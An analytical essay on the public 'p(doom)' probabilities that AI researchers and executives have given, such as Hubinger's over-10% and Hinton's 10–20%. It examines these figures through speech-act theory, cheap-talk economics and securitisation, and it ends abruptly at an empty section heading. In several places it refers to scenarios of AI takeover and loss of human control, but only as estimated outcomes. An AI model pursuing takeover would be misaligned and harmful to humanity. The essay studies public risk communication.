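# What Public Doom Probabilities from AI Leaders Do in Policy Debates

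## What p(doom) means and who has stated one

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight days later Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, spoke at a briefing on AI for US senators at the Capitol.

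Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Company heads, prize-winning scientists and their critics have all given one, and many of the best-known estimates are between 10% and 25%. For years, only a small circle of people in and around the AI laboratories gave such figures. In the week of Hubinger's post, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, p(doom) became a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

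### A number for a belief

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), opens with Graunt because anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. His probability was a frequency, meaning how often something happened among many similar cases.

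There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so a p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly someone believes something. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. The only requirement is that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction 10% must give survival 90%, and cannot consider extinction more likely within ten years than within a hundred. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and arrive at 2% and 60% without either being inconsistent.

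Specialists mostly know that these probabilities aren't measurements, but much of the public doesn't, as Cosmos Institute complains. A viewer who hears "one in five" on the news will tend to take it for a measurement. Hinton was talking about his own figure when he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

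### Where the term came from

The suspicion that a p(doom) estimate serves the person who states it dates back to the term's earliest known use, by a sceptic. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler, commenting on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one possible reason. The following year he used the term again to warn readers against taking their estimate from an organisation that wanted their donations to save the world.

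After that there are few recorded uses of the expression until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion. It spread after the public saw what new language models could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. That spring and summer, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, began to warn of catastrophe. By early 2024, guests at Bay Area dinner parties were opening conversations with "What's your p(doom)?" The question had become almost common even outside Silicon Valley, according to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025). Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, put hers at about 15%.

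In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the best-known public warning of that period, a single sentence that gives no probability. According to the sentence, reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction should be a priority worldwide, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, with Hinton at the top of the list. The signatories included the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

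Leaving out the number helped make such a wide coalition possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, put his own p(doom) above 80% that December, while Hassabis has said only that the risk is not zero, yet both could sign. The 22-word sentence also contains no date, mechanism or proposed law. Fortune (2023) nevertheless described the signatories as "calling for urgent regulation of AI", which the sentence does not do.

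### What a bare percentage leaves open

"My p(doom) is 10%" is incomplete unless the speaker also says which outcome they mean, by when, and whether they are assuming that someone builds the advanced AI in question. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the meanings in use: AI kills us within five to ten years; AI kills us within 80 to 200 years; we die shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work) arrives; or we die shortly after superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work) arrives. He estimated that there were about ten more.

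People who state a p(doom) do not always mean the same outcome. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote in the same exchange on X of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what counts as similarly bad. One answer comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is much broader than extinction, since it includes futures where people live on but have permanently lost control of their affairs. Estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly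 mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Hinton has given the same 10% to 20% for different events. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, it is the chance that AI systems "will take over", an estimate he said he shared with Elon Musk. Elsewhere it is the chance of extinction.

This matters for policy. *Taboo p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of two people with the same figure, one of whom expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and many live very well. They would probably want different laws. People can also state different figures while expecting the same future, as a reader of King's essay showed with an invented dialogue. Alice and Bob both think it very likely that humans will lose control to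 AI, and neither expects AI to kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and says 90%, while Bob considers it an acceptable tradeoff and says 5%. Their figures differ because they disagree about whether that future would be bad.

The period a p(doom) covers is easier to state, but it can easily get lost when the estimate is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to about 4% over four years (1 − 0.9^0.4) and about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9^10). Few people who give these estimates think the danger is constant. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported,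 and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. On his view, the risk through 2030 would probably be below 4%, so the changed date overstates his claim by more than the constant-risk calculation suggests. King noted that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

Then there is the condition, which can double or halve a figure without any change of opinion. Write P(A) for the probability that someone builds sufficiently advanced AI within the period, and P(C | A) for the probability of catastrophe given that they do. If less advanced AI poses no such threat, then

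P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligent AI is built and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. Her overall figure is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. She can truthfully answer 20% when asked "How dangerous is superintelligence?" and 10% when asked "How likely is it that AI destroys us?" If a newspaper printed both answers, she would seem to have contradicted herself.

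Two people can both say 10% and hold quite different views. One may be certain that advanced AI will arrive and think it 90% likely to be safe. The other may give its arrival a 10% chance and be sure it would be fatal. The second person has strong reason to want a ban on building it, while the first may see more use in safety research, since they expect AI to arrive anyway. Bengio explained part of his reasoning when he gave about 20% in July 2023. He put a 50% chance on AI reaching human-level ability within a decade, and a better than even chance on the AI, or people using it, then turning against humanity at scale. Those two inputs multiply to a little over 25%, so other considerations must have lowered his estimate. A reader replying to *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed always showing this reasoning by giving two numbers, p(doom | AGI) and p(AGI).

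An overall p(doom) also depends on a forecast of how people will behave. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, recommends separating the danger of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the danger all things considered. Someone may think the first danger is very high and still report a low p(doom) because she expects governments to intervene before anyone builds superintelligence. A legislator who took her low number as a reason not to intervene would undermine the assumption behind it.

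Defenders of the shorthand say it was only meant for rough sorting. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of AI companies for their number to decide what to discuss with them. If the answer is below 1%, the conversation starts with the arguments, on the assumption that the person has not met them. If it is 80%, the conversation goes straight to what a person in their job should do. The number does seem useful for sorting views that far apart. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, the answers were above 90% and below 0.1%, and no choice of definition is likely to close a gap that large. But the figures that matter most in public, between 10% and 25%, are so close together that the missing details could account for all of the difference.

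### Who has given a number

Hubinger's post was more specific than most. He specified the outcome and the period, and since he named no condition, his figure probably already allows for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive in time. Amodei's best-known figure is much less specific. At a conference in September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked him what probability he would give to AI ending in disaster, and Windows Central quoted him as replying, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." His answer does not define the outcome, give a period, or make clear whether the figure depends on any condition.

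| Person | Stated probability | Date | Outcome, period and condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no period |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | No number | October 2025 | A risk "big enough to take seriously" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade |
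| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% | October 2026 | Human extinction in the coming decades |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | Depends on the definition; includes humans dooming themselves with AI as one cause |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity; no period |
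| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 0% | June 2024 | AI wipes out humanity; no period |

The percentages alone are not enough to rank these people by how worried they are. Irving's 50% and Hinton's 10% to 20% would agree exactly if Irving meant extinction by doom and put the chance of superintelligence in the coming decades at between 20% and 40%. Aaronson's range is so wide largely because he declined to choose a definition for the questioner. The extremes are less sensitive to wording. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, and no plausible change of period or outcome would bring him near LeCun. Under the standard rule for revising beliefs, no evidence could change Andreessen's estimate, because a probability of exactly zero always stays at zero.

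Some of the most influential people in the field will not give a figure. Altman has called the probability "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis, asked in February 2024, said only that the risk was above zero and worth researching very carefully. Christiano published detailed estimates in 2023 but gave none when he announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety effort. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he wrote instead of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has said that he generally hates the question.

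Eliezer Yudkowsky also objects to using p(doom). This surprises people because he is the most famous pessimist about AI, and lists of p(doom) figures usually credit him with more than 95%. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records its writer's earlier assumption that he had more or less invented the concept. Yudkowsky would rather people asked each other what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction. Other participants in that discussion objected that this question is hard to answer and doesn't specify whose policy it would be. P(doom) has stayed in use partly because almost anyone can produce a figure on the spot.

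Hinton still gives his number but denies that it is a forecast. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, which *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises. He said he was not predicting anything, only trying to get across that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that you would not get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

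## What a speaker does by stating a probability of catastrophe

Hinton says he is not predicting anything when he gives his 10% to 20%. If so, he must be doing something else with the number. Speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy from the 1950s, treats saying something as a way of doing something, such as warning, promising or confessing. In *How to Do Things with Words*, its founder, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, distinguished three acts that a person can perform with a single sentence.

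Suppose someone in a field says of a bull, "It is going to charge." The locutionary act is uttering those words with that meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, which may be warning a companion or remarking on the bull's behaviour. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as making the companion run or laugh. Austin had a rough test for telling the last two apart. A person can warn someone by saying "I warn you that" but can't alarm someone by saying "I alarm you that".

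A sentence's words often don't settle which illocutionary act the speaker is performing. In *Speech-Act Theory*, Harris and McKinney give the example "You can't park your car there", which may be a description of local bylaws or an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* has an example closer to p(doom) because it concerns the future. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "There's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" might be an estimate when a researcher says it to a colleague over lunch, and a warning when she says it to a senator.

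A speaker has little control over how listeners react, as in Austin's example, "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him." Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced on X that day that he was leaving Anthropic. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

The American philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorted illocutionary acts into five classes.

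| Class | Point of the act | What an AI researcher might say (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertion | To tell people how things are | "I put the risk above 10%." |
| Directive | To get the hearer to do something | "Ban superintelligence." |
| Commitment | To bind the speaker to a future action | "I will leave if we train that model." |
| Expressive | To express a feeling about something | "I'm sorry that I helped build this." |
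| Declaration | To make something so by saying it | "I resign." |

Searle used two lists to explain how assertions differ from directives and commitments. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his list. If the wife's list says "bacon" and the man took pork chops, he cannot fix his mistake by changing the list. An assertion is like the detective's list, and a directive or commitment is like the wife's. A researcher who decides that her 10% was too high can state a lower number, but if she has promised to stop work at 10%, she has to stop.

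### When a warning succeeds

Warnings can be assertions or directives. Searle's example of an assertion is "I warn you that the bull is about to charge", and his example of a directive is "I warn you to stay away from my wife!" He added that a warning can be both at once. In his earlier book *Speech Acts* (1969), he set out conditions for a warning. There must be reason to think that a future event will happen and will be bad for the hearer. It must not already be obvious to both people that the event will happen, and the speaker must believe that it would be bad for the hearer.

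Austin added that a speaker has not warned an audience unless it hears him and takes his words in the right sense, a condition he called uptake. AI researchers may take a colleague's 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but Axios reported in September 2026 that people outside the laboratories were increasingly hearing a safety alarm. On Austin's account, the same sentence can therefore warn one audience without warning another.

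To state something, a speaker also has to be in a position to know it. Someone who says "There are fifty people in the next room" without having looked is only guessing, and Austin doubted whether a forecast of how people will behave is a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion but not to a conjecture. Hinton classed his own estimate as a conjecture when he called such estimates wild guesses.

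A warning can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. If the bull was never going to charge, Austin would call the warning mistaken. But someone who gives the bull a 10% chance of charging expects it to stay put, and if it does, that doesn't show she was mistaken. Austin's more general standard works better for probabilities. He asked whether the statement was the proper thing to say, given the facts, what the speaker knew of them and her purpose in speaking. Hearers can apply that standard to a p(doom) now by asking what evidence the speaker has.

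### Hubinger's post, clause by clause

Hubinger's post is three sentences long. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* prints it with the thread by Coxon that Hubinger was answering.

Hubinger's post begins "Jacob is correct here". Coxon had claimed, among other things, that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everybody by the end of the decade, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hubinger does not specify how much of this he accepts. He then discusses the belief and defends Anthropic, so he probably isn't conceding that his employer is irresponsible. He also doesn't adopt Coxon's deadline, since his own estimate covers the next ten years. Shendruk's mistaken "by 2030" may come from conflating the two posts.

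The next clause, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", is testimony. Hubinger can report what his colleagues believe, but he cannot believe it for them. In Austin's example, an anxious parent says "he promises, don't you Willy?", but little Willy has not promised anything until he says so himself. Any of Hubinger's colleagues could contradict him. One of them, Samuel Marks, backed him up and added that senior employees are generally the most worried. But the claim is weak, because "could" is compatible with a chance of one in a million. "Really" and "earnestly" add emphasis but are not evidence of sincerity, since a liar would use them too.

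Hubinger then says, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." "Personally" makes clear that he is reporting his own belief, not Anthropic's official estimate. The "greater than" sign sets only a minimum, which 11% and 60% would both satisfy. His sentence is about AI as well as his state of mind, so facts about AI can count against it. Austin made a similar point when he observed that if someone says "I think he did it", it is rude to answer "That's a statement about you." Hubinger could be wrong by misreporting how confident he is, or by being more or less confident than the evidence warrants.

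In the last sentence he defends the company's efforts but concedes that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He is better placed to make this admission than any other claim in the post, because it concerns the present and he runs one of the teams that would have to produce such a plan. People tend to believe a statement that harms the speaker's own position, because few would make one unless they thought it true. Whether this one harmed Anthropic is in dispute. Axios found the post widely described as either a terrible communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. If the post was marketing, the admission was hardly against the company's interest. But the number alone would have advertised the technology's power, and it is hard to see what a marketer would gain by adding that the company has no plan to make it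 safe.

Hubinger's post does not commit anyone to any action. He does not promise to resign or stop work at any level of risk, make any commitment on Anthropic's behalf, or ask anything of Congress or his readers. He did commit himself in the narrower sense Austin described, in which making a statement rules out some later ones. For example, he would contradict himself if he told a Senate committee the following month that the risk was negligible. His follow-up post does not contradict the first, because it was about present models and the first was about superintelligence.

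Some readers may still hear a request in Hubinger's post. People often make requests indirectly. For example, "You're standing on my foot" is normally a demand to move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this works only if the speaker intends the request and the hearer can tell. Asking a smoker whether he intends to quit may show only that the speaker hopes he will. Hubinger's post is more like the question to the smoker, because readers can infer that he would like something done, but not what or by whom. Coxon was more explicit. He urged researchers at the laboratories to consider calling for different conditions, and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Forlini objected that Coxon had failed to say what people are supposed to do. That objection applies better to Hubinger, although Coxon did not give the general public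 much to do either.

### Whether the post was a threat

The day after the posts, the computer scientist Cal Newport gave a much harsher reading of them in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argued that employees of an American company had publicly said they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and probably could not keep it from going off by accident. He added that they had said they had no interest in stopping. The posts he quotes contain no such statement, and he seems to have inferred it because they are still building.

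Hubinger's post was not a threat by the usual definitions. According to *Threatening revisited*, a verbal threat conveys both an intention to do something the hearer will dislike and an intention to intimidate the hearer. Hubinger conveyed no intention to kill anyone. In *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, unconditional warnings generally count as assertions and unconditional threats as commitments, and his post contains no commitment.

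Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that every threat is conditional, even if the speaker leaves the condition out, and that its purpose is to change the circumstances in which the hearer makes a decision. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes the victim's safety depend on handing over the money. A similar conditional for Anthropic would be that unless you let a careful company win, a careless one will build superintelligence. Coxon says that people at Anthropic do think roughly this way. But this would be a warning rather than a threat, though perhaps a self-serving one, because the harm would come from somebody else and would be no less likely if Anthropic's employees kept quiet.

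Newport does have a point about who is speaking, since people usually warn of dangers they did not create. One of Austin's examples is a notice that reads "This bull is dangerous", signed John Jones. Suppose Jones owns the bull, has no fence that can hold it, and is breeding a bigger one. His neighbours will want him to stop, and their complaint would be just as valid if he had never put up the notice. In an earlier essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport accused the AI companies of solemnly describing the harms their models will cause while acting helpless to prevent them. In his follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he described the employees as true believers and denied that their companies can build superintelligence. He was accusing them of recklessness, and "threatened" is stronger than his argument supports.

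Evidence of a demand, such as a message setting out what Anthropic wanted in return for slowing down, would best support the threat reading. A reader's fear would not be enough. Meaning also depends on convention as well as the speaker's intention. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, imagined an American soldier, captured by Italians, who tries to pass for a German officer by reciting the only German he knows, a line of poetry about lemon trees. He wants his captors to think that he is telling them he is a German officer, but the words do not mean that. Hubinger's words are, by convention, those of a worried man making assertions, and it would take good evidence to read them as anything else.

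### Predictions that prevent what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1936 that a public prediction about society becomes part of the situation it describes, whereas a prediction about Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton argued that Marx's prediction that workers would grow ever more miserable under capitalism encouraged them to organise, which helped to make it less true. A prediction that undermines itself in this way is called a self-defeating prophecy.

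A warning may not come true because people acted on it, so unlike a failed forecast, it isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act on a warning. Someone who expects them to act should forecast 2%, but to get them to act she should tell them about the 10%. She can do both honestly by stating the condition, as in "10% if we carry on as we are." Hubinger did not say whether his estimate allows for people responding to it.

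This gives people who warn an excuse that forecasters don't have. If no catastrophe happens, they can always say their warning prevented it. To support that claim, they would have to identify who changed course because of the warning and show that the change reduced the danger. The number also has to be about right. Hinton's comparison with a car that has a 10% chance of rolling over is persuasive only if the danger from AI is near 10%. If the chance were one in ten million, most people would get in the car. Even if Hinton is not forecasting, his warning depends on an estimate that could be badly wrong.

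Predicting an event can also help cause it. Merton's best-known example, from 1948, is a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, where he said people understand the stakes but race to be first because they believe no one else will act responsibly. If every laboratory reasons this way, fear of dangerous AI leads them to build it sooner.

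### How much a listener can learn

Listeners also have to decide how much to believe someone who may want something from them. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

In their standard example, the speaker knows a quantity *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. We can let *t* stand for how dangerous AI is. A legislator who does not know *t* listens to the speaker and then chooses how strict to make the law, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The legislator wants the strictness to equal *t*. The speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias that the legislator knows about. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the law's strictness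 and their own ideal.

If *b* is zero, the speaker can report *t* exactly and be believed. If *b* is 0.1, exact reports are no longer credible, because a speaker whom the legislator took at face value would add 0.1 to every one. The most the speaker can credibly convey is whether *t* is below or above 0.3. The legislator responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A speaker who knows that *t* is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has nothing to gain by exaggerating. In general the speaker can make *N* different messages credible only if

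2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or above, it allows only one, so the legislator learns nothing.

A listener who suspects that a speaker has an agenda therefore has some reason to hear "10%" as "high" and to ignore the difference between 10% and 25%. However, the model greatly simplifies the debate about AI by assuming that the speaker knows how great the danger is, which nobody does, and that the listener knows the speaker's bias. People disagree even about the direction of an Anthropic employee's bias. He might want strict laws because he is frightened, or lax ones because he wants his employer to prosper. Exaggeration can also damage a scientist's reputation. Acts that require a sacrifice, such as Coxon's resignation, are more informative than words because someone who did not hold the belief would be less likely to make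 the sacrifice.

### Naming an existential threat

Scholars of international relations have used Austin's ideas to explain how issues become matters of security. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation. A speaker presents something as an existential threat and so asks an audience to allow measures outside the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. This request is a securitising move, and it succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The move is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out.

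Hubinger had authority and described a threat to survival, but he offered no way out. Coxon named all three elements: a threat (extinction), a deadline (the end of the decade), and a way out (agreements between laboratories or a temporary ban). The week before, according to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Those measures would be drastic, but a bill that goes through Congress is ordinary politics. Securitisation in the theory's strict sense would be something like a president seizing data centres under emergency powers.

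Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to AI in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). He argued that China's central government had made AI a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its AI ambitions, so talk of security was helping to speed up AI development. A p(doom) of 10% is compatible with opposite policies. An American who became convinced that AI threatens human survival might want to ban it, or might want a crash programme to build it before China does.

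None of these theories can establish what a speaker intends. As Searle pointed out, people who assert something express belief in it even when they are insincere, so the analysis of Hubinger's post would be the same if he were lying. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde deliberately left speakers' motives aside, while Crawford and Sobel assumed them. Evidence of sincerity has to come from elsewhere. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people with these beliefs have been writing about them since the mid-2000s, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The fear therefore predates any plan to sell shares, but that does not show that a particular employee believes the number he gives.

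## Whether the statements are consistent across years, audiences and wordings

One check on sincerity is whether a speaker gives the same answer at different times and to different people. The check is imperfect, since a careful liar would also be consistent, and an honest person would change his answer if he learned something relevant. A speaker's figure may change because he changed his mind, is answering a different question, or is adjusting his words to his audience. A change in the question is fairly easy to spot in dated quotations, and a change of mind is believable if the speaker gives a reason for it. Tailoring is the hardest to establish, because it requires a record of what he told two audiences on the same subject at about the same time, or of what he says in private.

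In May 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg estimated on LessWrong a 5% to 50% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Some lists of p(doom) figures date this estimate to May 2025. Anyone relying on them would mistake an estimate made eleven years before ChatGPT for a reaction to it.

| Speaker and date | What he said | Outcome and period | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
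| Hinton, June 2024 | 10–20%, but over 50% on his own judgement | Existential threat; no period | AI safety researchers |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years | BBC radio |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems "will take over"; no period | US television |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "a not unreasonable estimate" | Human extinction; the presenter had ten years in mind | BBC television |
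| Amodei, July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong"; no period | Business conference |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation; no period | Venture investor's podcast |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | Washington policy conference |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 10–25% | Collapse of civilisation; no period | Bloomberg interview |
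| Musk, March 2024 | 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity; no period | Technology conference |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | AI goes bad; no period | Investment conference in Riyadh |
| Musk, February 2025 | 20% | Annihilation; no period | Joe Rogan's podcast |
| Altman, February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Superhuman machine intelligence; no period | His own blog |
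| Altman, January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | The bad case; no period | Event for start-up investors |
| Altman, May 2023 | "significant harm to the world" | His worst fears; no period | Senate hearing |
| Altman, October 2025 | "big enough to take seriously" | Doom; no period | Video interview |
| Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic"; no overall period | Australian news site |
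| Bengio, October 2025 | Even 1% would be unacceptable | Extinction, or the loss of democracy | *Wall Street Journal* |

### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has openly given two estimates of the existential risk from AI. In a question session published in June 2024 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said he personally thought the risk was above 50%. He usually says 10% to 20% because he takes into account the opinions of other people he knows, who think the danger is smaller.

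If his own estimate is 50% and his colleagues average 5%, he must give his own opinion a weight of about 22% and theirs about 78% to arrive at 15%, since 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% is about 15%. Deferring this much is sensible for one expert among many. But if every expert does it, each published number already includes other people's opinions, and a legislator who averages the numbers counts the same opinions several times.

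In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI doom was about 10% or 20%. A year later Hinton said on television that he happened to agree with Musk. The two estimates are therefore hardly independent, even when news stories list both men separately at 10% to 20%.

The best-known reported change in Hinton's estimate probably didn't happen. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) and Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) both described this as an increase from 10%. But Hinton had already given METR the same range six months earlier, and when the BBC asked whether he had changed his one-in-ten estimate, he said he hadn't really, then gave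 the range.

In September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, Hinton said on BBC *Newsnight* that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor quoted him. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he added that 1% would be silly and that nobody knows how to estimate it. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, was astonished that he broadly agreed with a chance of more than 10% within ten years. Calling someone else's number "not unreasonable" is weaker than volunteering it, and Hinton may not have been thinking about the period. But if he accepted ten years, 10% implied a higher risk per year than the 10% to 20% over thirty years that he had given in 2024.

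### Converting ten years into thirty

If the danger is the same every year, humanity has to survive three equally risky decades to get through thirty years. A 10% risk in ten years then becomes

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

in thirty. To go the other way, take the cube root of the chance of survival. Hinton's 10% to 20% over thirty years works out, for a single decade, at between

1 − 0.9^(1/3) = 3.5% and 1 − 0.8^(1/3) = 7.2%.

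By this calculation, his estimate for the coming decade rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9 in under two years, although the headline number stayed the same or fell.

The conversion works only if the danger stays constant over time. If each generation of systems is more dangerous than the last, a 10% risk in the first decade means more than 27% over three decades. If most of the danger comes in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, little risk remains afterward, and the thirty-year figure may be barely higher than the ten-year one.

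The conversion also fails when people are uncertain how dangerous AI is. A researcher might think there is an 80% chance that AI is harmless and a 20% chance that it leaves humanity a 50% chance of surviving each decade. Her ten-year figure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Her thirty-year figure is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5%, well short of 27%. The danger is constant in both scenarios, but each decade that humanity survives is evidence that AI is harmless. Nearly everyone who states a p(doom) is uncertain in this way, so 27% is probably too high for anyone who doesn't expect the danger to grow.

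Hinton's own explanation was about timing. He told *Newsnight* that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. When he left Google in May 2023, he gave the same 30 to 50 years as his old guess for when AI would become smarter than people, so he probably ties the danger to that event. If so, the first section's formula, which multiplies the chance that advanced AI arrives by the chance of catastrophe if it does, accounts for everything he said. The figures below keep the chance of catastrophe, given arrival, at 20% and use invented arrival chances.

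| Date of estimate | Arrival within 10 years | Catastrophe within 10 years | Arrival within 30 years | Catastrophe within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 25% | 5% | 75% | 15% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 10% | 85% | 17% |

The 15% fits what he told BBC radio in 2024, and the 10% fits his *Newsnight* remark. The 17% fits the 10% to 20% for "the coming decades" that he gave in October 2026. The constant-risk conversion would have made that range look like a contradiction. In this example, he now expects superintelligence sooner but doesn't think it is any more dangerous. That would be honest updating, and he did state the new timing openly. But 凤凰网 pointed out that he didn't explain why he had shortened it, so a listener can't judge whether the update was justified.

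Most pairs of figures are easy to reconcile in this way. A speaker would clearly contradict himself only if he gave a higher probability for ten years than for thirty, on the same day and for the same outcome. Nobody in the table has done so, but most of them never specify a time period, so such a contradiction would be hard to detect.

### Amodei's number and Amodei's advice

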